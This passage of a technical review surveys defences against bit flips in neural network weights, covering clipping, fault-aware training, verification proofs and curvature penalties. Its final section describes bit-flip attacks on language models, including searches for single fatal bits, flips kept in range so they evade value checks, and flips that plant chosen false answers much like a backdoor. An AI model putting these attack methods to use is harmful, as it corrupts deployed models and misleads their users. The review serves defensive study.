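Clipping produced most of the improvement. When 1% of bits were flipped, clipping with a separate limit for each layer raised accuracy by 25 points, and training on flips added less than one more. Training on flips helped more when the whole network shared a single clipping limit, at higher error rates, and at lower precision. With 4-bit weights, 1.5% of bits flipped and a single limit, it raised accuracy from 84.2% to 90.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, training on flips had a smaller advantage over clipping.

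Normalisation also mattered. These networks normalise within each image, over groups of units. With batch normalisation instead, a network with weights clipped at 0.1 reached 81.7% accuracy with 1% of bits flipped, compared with 91.1% in the table. Many common image networks use batch normalisation, so they may gain less.

Neither team tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether sharpness-aware quantisation would add anything to a clipped network. Stutz and colleagues report that clipping also protects against small changes to all the weights at once, so it seems to produce some flatness without the uphill step used in sharpness-aware training.

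Protecting a network's weights against bit flips does not protect its inputs and intermediate results, which the same memory stores temporarily. In a network trained with clipping and weight flips, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 77.6% when 0.5% of the bits in the input images were flipped, and to 80.2% when 0.5% of the bits in the intermediate results were flipped. Training on flips in weights, inputs and intermediate results together raised these figures to 86.2% and 86.5%. But it lowered accuracy without flips to 90.8%, and accuracy with 1% of the weight bits flipped from 93.6% to 88.9%.

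### From one chip to another

Earlier researchers trained networks on the measured pattern of weak cells in a particular chip. Malhotra and Gupta worry that training on faults may not work well when several kinds of fault can occur.

Stutz and colleagues found that networks trained on one fixed pattern of bit flips overfit to it. They trained a clipped network on a fixed set of flips covering 2.5% of its bits. Its accuracy was 92.6% with that set and 38.4% with other random sets of the same size. For an unclipped network trained the same way, reducing the flips to a subset covering 1% of the bits lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 85.9%, apparently because the network had learned to rely on the missing flips.

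Drawing new flips at every training step avoids this problem. Stutz and colleagues tested the resulting networks on flips measured in real chips that were not used in training. On one chip, whose errors were close to random, accuracy was 92.4% with about 2.75% of bits flipped. On another, accuracy was 92.7% with about 1.1% of bits flipped. The second chip's errors ran along columns of the memory and mostly turned 0 into 1, so they could hit the leading bits of many weights at once. This pattern is harder to withstand, since it did about as much damage with fewer than half the flips, but the training still largely protected the networks against it.

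### Flips chosen by an attacker

Progressive bit search was too slow to run inside training, so Stutz and colleagues designed a faster attack. It shifts all the weights in the direction that increases the loss, converts them back to integers and keeps the largest changes, up to a fixed number of weights. In each of those weights, it flips only the most significant bit that changed. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds, each taking at most a fifth of a second.

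They reported the worst result from 80 attempts with different starting points and settings. Some attempts tried to cause any error, while others tried to push every image into one class. Each attacked the whole network or only its first or last layer. They also trained networks on this attack instead of random flips.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. All the networks except the first had weights clipped at 0.05.

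| Training | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 480 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoding only | 95.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Clipping | 94.7% | 79.5% | 39.2% | 20.9% | 16.1% |
| Clipping and random flips | 94.6% | 85.3% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 94.5% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 44.9% | 22.6% |

Training on random flips worked about as well as training on chosen ones, except when the attacker flipped 320 bits. This is surprising because random noise had seemed poor preparation for an attack. The size and number of the errors probably explain the result. At p = 2%, training flips about 880,000 bits at every step, including 110,000 leading bits, while the attacker flips a few hundred in total.

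Training on chosen flips was also sensitive to the attack's settings, and allowing more than 160 flips in training brought no further benefit on CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearer on handwritten digits, where accuracy after 240 chosen flips was 58.3%, compared with 18.8% with random-flip training and 9.9% with clipping alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, 240 chosen flips reduced every network's accuracy to below 4%.

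Measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. On the unclipped CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 91.5% after 320 flips meant to cause errors of any kind, but 8.8% after 320 flips meant to push every image into one class. On the clipped network, accuracy was 75.0% after 320 flips chosen by progressive bit search, but 39.2% after an attack confined to the first layer.

The paper also reports that progressive bit search needed an average of 2,253 flips to ruin the network trained on random flips. It compares this with 541 flips for a binarised ResNet-20, which the targeted attack in *T-BFA* later reduced to 35. The 2,253 figure likewise greatly overstates how many flips an attacker needs, since the new attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 19.6% with 640.

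Even so, these defences have better evidence behind them than most, because the team attacked each finished network directly and in several ways. The attacker was also stronger than a real one in one respect, since it could flip any bit, whether or not the memory cell would allow it. But the tests did not cover networks that keep their biases in 32 bits, where Abumandour and colleagues found the most damaging flips.

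### Later methods that train on faults

The October 2026 paper *BARE-AI* cites two later methods of this kind. FAT-RABBIT (2024) applies fault-aware training to bit-flip attacks. A 2023 method makes the quantisation range learnable, to resist both random and chosen flips. Learning the range makes sense because it determines how far a flip can move a weight.

*Aegis*, the design with extra exits spread through the network, trains on faults without changing the original weights. It uses gradients to find vulnerable bits, flips them in a copy of the network and records each damaged layer's output. The small classifier attached to that layer then learns to give the right answer from both damaged and normal outputs. This suits an owner who cannot retrain the main network. However, the damaged examples come from one way of choosing bits, and another attack may produce different errors.

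### What has a proof

A better attack could lower any of these results, so other researchers have looked for proofs that cover every change within a stated limit.

In 2020, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published a way to prove that a network's answer to a given input cannot change as long as each weight in a layer moves by no more than a fixed amount. This proof is useful against rounding or slight noise, but it cannot cover a flip of a weight's leading bit. The proof would have to allow every weight in the layer to move as far as the flip moves one. The weights could then all become zero, and the network would give the same answer to every input.

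Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, tries to prove that flipping bits in any single weight or bias of a quantised network won't change its answer for a given input. It considers changes to only one parameter at a time, up to a set number of flips, which was between one and four in their tests. It can also cover a whole region of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of an image.

The first stage replaces the parameter with a range containing every value it could take. For example, one flip can turn a 4-bit weight stored as −1 into −2, −3, −5 or 7. The tool checks the range from −5 to −1 and the value 7 separately. It carries each range through the network and calculates upper and lower limits on every unit's output. If these limits guarantee that the right class still has the highest score, the parameter is safe. If they are too loose to tell, the tool splits the range in half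 and tries again.

This stage can fail to prove that a safe parameter is safe, because the limits are cautious and the range includes values such as −4 that no single flip produces. A second stage therefore gives the remaining parameters to an exact solver. It represents each possible flipped value by a switch, allows exactly one switch to be on and searches for an input whose answer changes. If it finds such an input, the flip is harmful. If the search finishes without finding one, the network is safe for those inputs. The search can take very long, so Zhang and colleagues limited it to one hour per task.

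The checks covered every parameter in the networks below, which had only fully connected layers. Each task combines a network, a set of inputs and a maximum number of bit flips. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, and its tasks test whether a safety rule still holds after the flips.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|
| 12 small digit classifiers | 8,280 to 52,460 | 2,160 of 2,160 |
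| Digit classifiers, 3 layers of 100 units | 109,700 | 326 of 360 |
| Digit classifiers, 5 layers of 100 units | 129,900 | 306 of 360 |
| ACAS Xu, 6 layers of 50 units | about 13,000 | 147 of 165 |

For the two larger kinds of digit classifier, the first stage took about 12 minutes per task with a single exact image and about 34 minutes when the pixels could vary. The team also ran the first stage on networks of up to 6 million parameters, but only on a random sample of their weights and biases.

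The tool settles a task by either proving that no flip is harmful or finding one that is. For the larger digit classifiers with 8-bit weights, it proved that no single flip could change the answer for any of the 20 test images. For a smaller classifier, with five layers of 50 units, every test image had at least one flip that changed its answer. On ACAS Xu, the tool found a flip that broke the safety rule in 133 of the 147 settled tasks. Changing one answer is a much smaller failure than ruining a network, but one wrong answer from a collision-avoidance system can be enough to cause a collision.

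The proofs do not cover the attacks that ruin whole networks, which flip bits in several weights. Zhang and colleagues leave changes to any two parameters to future work, because the largest network they checked in full has about 8.4 billion pairs to consider. They also store biases in the same 8-bit format as the weights, so the proofs do not apply to high-precision blocks.

The tool may be more useful for deciding what to protect. In most of the networks it checked in full, the first stage cleared over 99% of the parameters, leaving a short list that the owner could guard or check more often. An attacker with a copy of the network could use the same list to choose targets.

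## Penalising curvature, and testing it on real bit flips

In a 32-bit network, one flip can turn a weight of 0.002 into 6.8 × 10³⁵. In *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a flat basin helps even against changes this large. They added a penalty to ordinary training for curvature in the loss, then flipped bits in the trained networks one at a time, as Hong and colleagues had done in 2019. Sanghyun Hong worked on both studies. The detailed figures come from the 2025 preprint of the journal article.

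### Estimating curvature with random signs

Hessian-aware training penalises the trace of the Hessian, so it has nearly the same aim as random weight perturbation. The size of the matrix makes this difficult. The smallest network in the study has 21,840 weights, so its Hessian has about 477 million entries.

A standard method estimates the trace of the Hessian H without writing out the matrix. It draws a list z of random +1s and −1s, one for each weight, and calculates zᵀHz. For example, if a network has two weights and the rows of H are (4, 1) and (1, 2), the trace is 4 + 2 = 6, and there are four possible choices of z.

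| z | Hz | zᵀHz |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (5, 3) | 8 |
| (1, −1) | (3, −1) | 4 |
| (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | 4 |
| (−1, −1) | (−5, −3) | 8 |

The average is 6. The diagonal entries always contribute their full value, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, while the off-diagonal entries change sign with z and cancel on average. In a real network, Hz is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along z. The computer can find it by differentiating the gradient, without storing H.

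Training then minimises

L(w) + λ tr(H)

where L(w) is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pranto and colleagues used λ = 1 for handwritten digits, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet. The penalty applies only when the estimated curvature exceeds its earlier level. At other steps, the network trains on the ordinary loss alone.

A small trace doesn't guarantee a flat basin, since curvatures of 100 and −99 add up to 1. At the bottom of a basin no curvature is negative, so this cancellation matters mainly during training. *HERO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an older method, avoids the problem by penalising the sum of the squared curvatures (eigenvalues), which is 22 for the matrix above. To save time, it estimates this sum from a single direction, by moving the weights a short way along the gradient and measuring how much the gradient changes. It also updates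 the weights with the gradient from the shifted point, as SAM does.

Yang and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on new data and after rounding. They report accuracy gains of over 10% compared with ordinary training for some networks rounded to 4 or 5 bits.

### Counting erratic parameters

Pranto and colleagues compared the methods on their smallest digit classifier, where they could test all 32 bits of every weight. As in the 2019 study, a weight is erratic if flipping one of its bits can lower accuracy by more than 10%.

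| Training | Erratic parameters |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.3% |
| SAM | 48.6% |
| HERO | 47.0% |
| Hessian-aware | 38.8% |

SAM made no difference, and HERO's gain amounts to fewer than 300 weights. Hessian-aware training removed about 2,000 of the 10,544 erratic parameters.

They then tried larger networks, including DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer. Testing every bit of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 would have taken 503 days, so they flipped only its exponent bits, and only the top exponent bit in the ImageNet networks. In ResNet-50 they also sampled half of the convolutional weights.

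| Network and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Hessian-aware | Erratic, ordinary | Erratic, Hessian-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.6% | 98.9% | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 93.7% | 40.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.1% | 43.4% | 36.6% |
| DeiT-tiny, ImageNet | 72.2% | 71.9% | 43.7% | 36.8% |

The preprint's percentages for ResNet-50 don't match its counts. It lists 5.3 million erratic weights out of 13.79 million tested, which is 38%, and 4.5 million after the new training, or about 32%. By these counts, the improvement is about 6 percentage points instead of the reported 6.8.

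Pranto and colleagues call the differences in accuracy negligible. That seems fair for most of the networks, but LeNet's error rate rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, and ResNet-50 lost a full percentage point of accuracy.

The number of bits whose flip removes 90% to 100% of a network's accuracy also fell by 20% to 50%, so some flips that used to remove nearly all of the accuracy now remove less of it. This is arguably a better result than the drop in erratic parameters.

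A drop from 40% to 34% gives little protection against an attacker who knows the weights and needs only one harmful flip. About 3.7 million weights in the ResNet-18 are still erratic. If most of them have one harmful bit, the attacker has to examine about a fifth more flippable memory cells, on average, to find one that matches the position of such a bit. An attacker flipping bits at random needs about 66 flips, up from about 55, for an even chance of serious damage.

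### Does SAM really not help?

In the journal version, Pranto and colleagues conclude that methods designed for better accuracy on new data, such as SAM, do not make networks more resilient to parameter corruption. Their evidence is much narrower, because the direct comparison used only one digit classifier with 21,840 weights. SAM also lowered that classifier's accuracy with undamaged weights. SAM usually raises accuracy, so its settings may have been poor for this network. A better radius might have given a different count, though probably not a very different one.

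The size of the weight changes caused by bit flips is a stronger reason to expect SAM to fail here. During training, SAM only evaluates the loss under weight changes whose total length is usually well below 1, whereas a flip in the top exponent bit typically changes a single weight by 10³⁴ or more.

SAM does help against some smaller changes to the weights. SAM networks coped better than ordinary ones with the random noise that Jacobson and colleagues added, and a version of SAM adapted to rounded weights helped against actual bit flips in Malhotra and Gupta's 4-bit networks. The negative result is therefore best read as specific to single flips in 32-bit weights.

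*FAT-RABBIT* (2024) also reports that networks resist bit-flip attacks when trained with M-SAM, a new variant of SAM for large bit-wise changes. But it combines M-SAM with training on faults, which may account for much of the resistance.

### Why would flatness matter at 10³⁵?

HERO's theory gives a way to see how strange the result is. At the bottom of a basin with largest curvature v, a change to the weights must have a length of at least

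√(2c/v)

to raise the loss by c. The formula treats the loss as exactly quadratic, which is reasonable only for small changes. Suppose a rise of 1 is acceptable. To tolerate the flip of length 1.28 from the 8-bit example, the network needs a curvature below about 1.2, which training might achieve. To tolerate a change of 6.8 × 10³⁵, it needs a curvature below 4 × 10⁻⁷². No penalty can usefully lower a curvature to that level by degrees.

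Pranto and colleagues offer a numerical explanation. They recorded how far each single-bit error moved a weight and found that their networks needed larger changes to lose 10% of their accuracy. They argue that the change needed can exceed the range of a 32-bit float. This is hard to accept for a weight with any real influence. With ReLU units, the effect of a very large positive weight on the next unit grows in proportion to the weight. If the network becomes ten times less sensitive, a harmful change must be ten times as large, but a flip that produces such a weight still exceeds that size by some thirty orders of magnitude.

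Smaller flips, where curvature plausibly matters, can explain less than half of the gain. About 93% of the harmful flips in the small digit classifier were in the top exponent bit, and the other 7% can account for at most about 800 erratic parameters. The new training reduced the number of erratic parameters by 2,062, so at least 1,200 weights must have become able to survive the enormous change caused by flipping the top exponent bit.

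A more likely explanation is that these weights came to receive an input of exactly zero on most images. Even a weight of 10³⁵ contributes nothing when multiplied by zero. ReLU units often output zero. If a unit outputs zero on 95% of images, a flip in a weight it feeds can spoil at most 5% of the answers, which is too few for the weight to count as erratic.

The curvature penalty could produce such zeros. In the last layer, as in the OneFlip example, curvature grows with the square of a weight's input, so lowering the trace tends to shrink those inputs. Reducing an input from 1 to 0.1 does not protect against a flip of this size, but reducing it to zero removes the danger. If this explanation is right, the penalty works because it makes units output zero, and the width of the basin matters little.

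A pruning result in the preprint fits this idea. The Hessian-aware ResNet-18 kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Pranto and colleagues removed up to 70% of its weights, by which point the ordinary network's accuracy had collapsed. A network with many silent units would behave this way, but so would one in a flat basin, because pruning removes the smallest weights and so changes each of them only slightly. Counting how often each unit outputs zero, with and without the penalty, would help distinguish the two explanations.

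### The gains by layer

Pranto and colleagues also plotted the loss around each layer of LeNet. Their training flattened the fully connected layers near the output much more than the two convolutional layers near the input. They expected the erratic parameters to follow the same pattern.

| Network | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, Hessian-aware | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, Hessian-aware |
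|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 56.9% | 51.0% | 45.6% | 35.1% |
| LeNet | 65.7% | 56.4% | 47.8% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.1% | 33.6% | 44.9% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 38.2% | 32.2% | 37.6% | 32.2% |

In the first three networks, the fully connected layers did gain more. ResNet-18's fully connected layer has only 5,120 of the network's 11 million weights, so the ResNet-18 result is less dramatic than it looks. Pranto and colleagues reasonably conclude that networks made almost entirely of convolutional layers benefit less. They suggest that shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it, already make the loss around those layers fairly flat.

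The preprint describes the fully connected layers as gaining more than the convolutional layers in every network, but in ResNet-50 they gained 5.4 points and the convolutional layers gained 6.0. Pranto and colleagues calculated the penalty for ResNet-50 only on its last layer, so the convolutional layers improved without any direct penalty on their own curvature. This fits poorly with the idea that flattening a layer protects it, whether they fine-tuned the last layer alone, as the main text describes, or the whole network, as the appendix states.

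The choice of optimiser may explain part of this. According to the appendix, ordinary training of the digit and CIFAR-10 networks used stochastic gradient descent, while Hessian-aware training used RMSProp, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. For the digit classifiers, the other settings stayed the same, apparently including a learning rate of 0.1. That is very high for RMSProp, and large steps can make ReLU units output zero for every image. Training an ordinary network with RMSProp and no penalty would show how many of the erratic parameters the change of optimiser alone removes.

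The theory of flat basins should work best for rounding, and the rounding results are mostly good. With 2 bits per weight in the fully connected layers and 4 bits in the convolutional layers, Hessian-aware training raised the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy from 68.2% to 78.7%, and LeNet's from 57.0% to 73.9%, compared with ordinary training. With 4 bits per weight in every layer, however, LeNet was slightly less accurate after Hessian-aware training (97.4%) than after ordinary training (98.7%).

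### Several flips chosen by a search

Pranto and colleagues also attacked two ImageNet networks with progressive bit search, which uses the gradient to pick harmful flips one at a time. The table gives the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

| Network | Ordinary | Hessian-aware |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 31 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 29 |

They note that Rowhammer can usually flip fewer than 10 to 20 bits in well-protected memory, so an attack that needs about 30 flips could be infeasible. But memory varies widely, and Roy and colleagues produced thousands of flips on one ordinary module.

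The comparison rests on little data. The figures for ordinary training are identical to the medians that Rakin, He and Fan published for 8-bit networks in 2019, and the preprint gives a single figure for each defended network. Hector and colleagues found that flip counts on smaller networks can vary severalfold by chance between training runs. The similar gain on both ImageNet networks is somewhat reassuring, but repeated runs would be much better evidence.

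An outside test found almost no benefit. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, retrained an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several published defences and attacked each resulting model with progressive bit search. They also repeated the attack with an error-correcting code on the 1% of weights most sensitive to flips, assuming that the code repairs every flip in the four leading bits of those weights. Their own method, LEAN, penalises the few largest weights in each layer, which set the scale and so how much a flip changes a weight, and also penalises the steepest gradients.

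| Training | 10 flips | 25 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips, with code | 200 flips, with code | 300 flips, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41% | 11% | 10% | 93% | 26% | 17% |
| Hessian-aware | 44% | 11% | 10% | 95% | 31% | 22% |
| LEAN | 81% | 36% | 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Ordinary, another run | 86% | 11% | 10% | 95% | 93% | 78% |

Hessian-aware training was three points ahead of ordinary training after 10 flips and level with it after 25. The three-point lead means little, because another ordinary network, from a different 200-epoch training run (last row), kept 86% after 10 flips. That network also outlasted the Hessian-aware one once both had the code.

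Rahaman and Bhunia measured a weight's sensitivity as its gradient multiplied by the change in its value when its leading bit is flipped. They set a threshold that 1.00% of the weights in the ordinary network exceeded. In the Hessian-aware network, 1.01% exceeded it, so the penalty had not reduced the share of highly sensitive weights.

This test may be unfair to Hessian-aware training. Rahaman and Bhunia gave every defence the ten-epoch fine-tuning schedule they designed for LEAN, while Pranto and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with the penalty for 90 epochs. But Pranto and colleagues also used fine-tuning for ResNet-50. The two results come from different datasets and don't strictly contradict each other, but the claimed two- to threefold gain now needs independent replication on ImageNet.

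*LEAN* also shows that training that smooths the loss can lower gradients without making bit flips less harmful. When Rahaman and Bhunia strongly penalised only the steepest gradients, the share of weights above the threshold fell from 1.00% to 0.35%. But when they flipped real bits, the 100 worst flips they found raised the loss by an average of 0.031, the same as in the ordinary network, and accuracy was only 26% after a 10-flip attack. Penalising only the largest weights reduced the average rise to 0.012, because it halved the typical size of a flip. Stutz and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from clipping weights.

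### An attacker who knows about the penalty

Progressive bit search ran on the networks after Hessian-aware training, so the attacker could read their final weights and gradients. But the search is general-purpose, and neither it nor the single-flip test was designed specifically for networks trained this way.

An adaptive attacker would probably start with the layers near the input, which the training flattens least. Galil and colleagues' sign-flip attack works on those layers without gradients, so smoothing the loss would not disrupt it. In quantised networks, the attacker could also target the biases and normalisation weights that remain at high precision. Abumandour and colleagues did this to networks with weights quantised to various bit widths and succeeded in up to 98.7% of runs. A flat basin would have to survive the same kind of change to those parameters as in a 32-bit network.

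### The cost of training

Penalising curvature slows training, because the computer has to differentiate the curvature estimate as well as the loss. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, one pass through the training data took 342 seconds instead of 36. The digit classifiers took four to six times as long as usual.

Pranto and colleagues reduced the computation by estimating the trace only for the layers nearest the output. A pass took 43 seconds when they used the last two layers of ResNet-18. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the last layer alone added about 19% to the training time, while using the last four more than doubled it. This shortcut relies on the assumption that the last layers are the most sensitive. That may hold for some networks, but in the attacks on convolutional networks described earlier, flips near the input often did more damage.

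### Combining it with checksums and decoys

A network that tolerates flips slightly better could still make other defences cheaper, and Pranto and colleagues tested this with two existing systems.

RADAR, which Jingtao Li and colleagues published in 2021, divides the weights into groups and stores a short checksum for each. While the network runs, RADAR recalculates the checksums, and if one no longer matches, it sets every weight in that group to zero. This removes the corrupted weights but also undamaged ones, so the network doesn't fully recover. Pranto and colleagues adapted RADAR to guard the erratic parameters and measured accuracy after 15 flips.

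| Network and data | Training | After 15 flips | After repair by RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 18.0% | 81.1% |
| | Hessian-aware | 27.9% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| | Hessian-aware | 15.3% | 64.9% |

The preprint describes these flips as random, but 15 random flips would rarely reduce an ImageNet network to 0.2% accuracy, so a search probably chose them. The repaired networks gained 7.1 and 4.7 points from the training.

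Larger groups need fewer checksums. With groups of 64 weights instead of 8, the Hessian-aware ResNet-20 recovered to 80.9%, about the same as the ordinary network with the smaller groups. Storage fell from 8.2 to 3.2 kilobytes and checking time from 0.06 to 0.02 milliseconds. Pranto and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary network with groups of 64, so it is unclear how much of the saving depends on the new training.

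NeuroPots, a 2023 defence by Qi Liu and colleagues, adds decoy neurons in places an attacker is likely to target. The system monitors the decoys and keeps a protected copy of their weights, so it can detect and undo flips there. The table shows the average number of flips needed to lower accuracy by more than 10%, over five runs.

| Network | Decoys | Flips, ordinary | Flips, Hessian-aware | Flips, Hessian-aware with fewer decoys |
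|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 25 | 11 | 21 | 12, with 10 decoys |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 15 | 34 | 15, with 20 decoys |
| ResNet-50 | 150 | 17 | 31 | 16, with 30 decoys |

With the same number of decoys, an attack needed about twice as many flips. Alternatively, the owner could remove 60% to 80% of the decoys and keep the original level of protection. For ResNet-50, removing them cut the time to answer from 0.84 to 0.37 seconds and the extra storage from 99 to 34 kilobytes. These are the most practical gains in the study, and they are larger than the spread between runs. But they depend on the attacker targeting the decoys, and one who knew where the decoys were could search the other weights instead.

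## Bit flips and flat-basin training in language models

A language model with 8 billion weights has about 300 times as many as ResNet-50. Tests with random flips show that nearly all of these weights can be damaged a few at a time with little effect, as would be expected if many of them were redundant. But a few are so important that one flip can ruin the model.

### Rare collapses from random flips

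A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit real text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. A perplexity of 25 means that this mean is 4%, as if the model were guessing among 25 equally likely tokens each time.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small model whose normal perplexity is about 25. Each bit had a 0.03% chance of being flipped, so each trial had roughly 200,000 flips. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

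They then examined representative failures and found bits that could each cause a collapse when flipped alone, which they call single points of failure. One flip raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.2 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B, and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The explanation is the size of some activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. In the OPT-125M layer that Liu and Chen examined, most activations lie between about −0.2 and 0.2, but one channel (a fixed position in the list of activations) reaches about 6. The layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a flip that changes a weight by 1 shifts the sum by at most about 0.2 for an ordinary channel but by up to about 6 for the extreme one. In all three models, the fatal bit belonged to a weight that multiplies one of the two most extreme channels in its layer.

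Larger models are not reliably safer. At the same flip rate, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in 34 of 1,000 trials, the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B in two, and Llama-2-7B, which is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B, in one.

If every collapse of Qwen2.5-7B came from one bit acting alone, about 115 fatal bits among about 52 billion would produce the observed collapse rate of 3.4%. A single random flip would then hit a fatal bit about twice in a billion tries. Redundancy therefore protects well against an occasional accidental flip, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can search for the fatal bits.

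### Collapse from one chosen flip

Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight can make the weight so large that the program stops with an error. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) allows only flips that keep a weight within the range of its layer's other weights, so that the damaged model keeps running. This restriction also hides the flips from a check for unusually large values.

Their search scores each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change that a permitted flip can make to it. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.5. Flipping its sign changes it to −0.5, a change of 1, which is larger than any other permitted flip would make. If its gradient is 3, its score is 3 × 1 = 3. The search tries the 100 flips with the highest scores, measures the model's accuracy after each one and keeps the flip that lowers accuracy the most.

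A permitted flip can't move a weight further than the width of its layer's range of weight values. The search checks each layer's weights in order of gradient size, largest first, and skips the rest of the layer once the gradient times that width is too small to reach the top 100. In Qwen3-14B, the search scored 15,569 weights instead of 14.8 billion, and the attack took 18 minutes on one GPU.

Guo and colleagues attacked seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. They tested the models on MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, and on classifying short texts as positive or negative. In the 16-bit versions, a single bit flip reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on both tests. Guessing would score 25% and 50%, so the models had stopped giving usable answers.

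The table shows the number of single bit flips found by the search that push MMLU accuracy below 25%. The 8-bit versions still store some numbers, such as biases and normalisation weights, in 16 bits, and the attacker may or may not be able to reach them.

| Model | 16-bit version | 8-bit version, all numbers | 8-bit version, 8-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 62 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 3 | 2 |
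| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |

These counts are minimums, because the search tests so few candidates, and they show no steady decline with model size. When only the 8-bit weights could be attacked, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test, and the other three took three to seven flips. Gemma3-12B is the clearest example of a model whose weak points are in the remaining 16-bit numbers, the same kind of block that Abumandour and colleagues attacked.

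The damage carried over to other tasks. Flips chosen using MMLU also reduced Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Protecting only one part of the model would not be enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded the table of weights with the most fatal bits in Llama-3.1-8B from their search, they found 18 more fatal bits elsewhere.

An earlier team flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, and the model still scored 94% on the positive-or-negative test. Guo and colleagues reduced its score to 0% with one flip. As with image classifiers, a failed search had made the model look much safer than it was.

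### Wrong answers in readable sentences

A model that produces gibberish is easy to spot. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, looked for flips that make the answers wrong but keep the sentences readable. They put two simple questions to the model and removed the pronouns, prepositions and similar words from its answers. For a question about the tallest mountain, this leaves words such as "Everest" and "Nepal". The search then looks for flips that lower

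S² + P

where S is the total probability that the model gives these key words over the whole answer, and P is the perplexity. Lowering S suppresses the right answer, and keeping P low preserves the fluency. Without P in the loss, the attack produced near-gibberish, and without S it barely affected accuracy.

The table shows the effect of 50 bit flips on 8-bit models. Accuracy and naturalness are both measured on GSM8K, and naturalness is scored out of 100.

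| Model | Accuracy before | After | Naturalness before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.3% | 12.3% | 78.1 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 7.6% | 66.0 | 63.0 | 19.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 8.7% | 83.4 | 66.8 | 23.9 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% | 0.0% | 91.2 | 60.8 | 28.1 | 114.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% | 9.1% | 83.8 | 61.2 | 11.0 | 65.7 |

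The naturalness scores make the attack look better than it is. GPT-4o assigned them under instructions to be as generous as possible and to ignore whether the text made sense. Under those rules, meaningless text can score between 60 and 80 if some of its words are recognisable. One damaged model named Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain, which is defensible if one measures from the sea floor. When asked for the boiling point of water, it replied that it was hoping for an answer like 0.7C. The attack would probably get past a filter for gibberish, but an owner who ran a few test questions would notice it at once.

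In the main tests on 4-bit models, the attack made 100 flips. The choice of bit mattered more in these models because their number format uses a lookup table, so the leading bit often isn't the one that changes a weight most. Xu and colleagues flipped 500 leading bits in Llama-3.1-8B with no noticeable effect. When they instead chose the bit that changed each weight most, 40 flips sharply reduced accuracy.

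### Chosen answers to chosen questions

A more selective attacker wants false answers to particular questions and normal behaviour otherwise, much like a backdoor with an ordinary question as its trigger. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, targeted two questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain. Their loss falls as the model gives more probability to the key words of the false answer. Before choosing a flip, the search measures the harm to unrelated questions or text and weighs it against the progress towards the false answer.

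The main tests changed only the output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for the next token. Four flips in the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B, or three in the 16-bit version, made it name William Henry Harrison (the ninth president) and Mount Chimborazo. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needed seven flips in either format, and Llama-3.1-8B needed 13 or 14. The models already scored all of these false answers as fairly plausible. Making the 16-bit Qwen3-8B answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and did more damage elsewhere.

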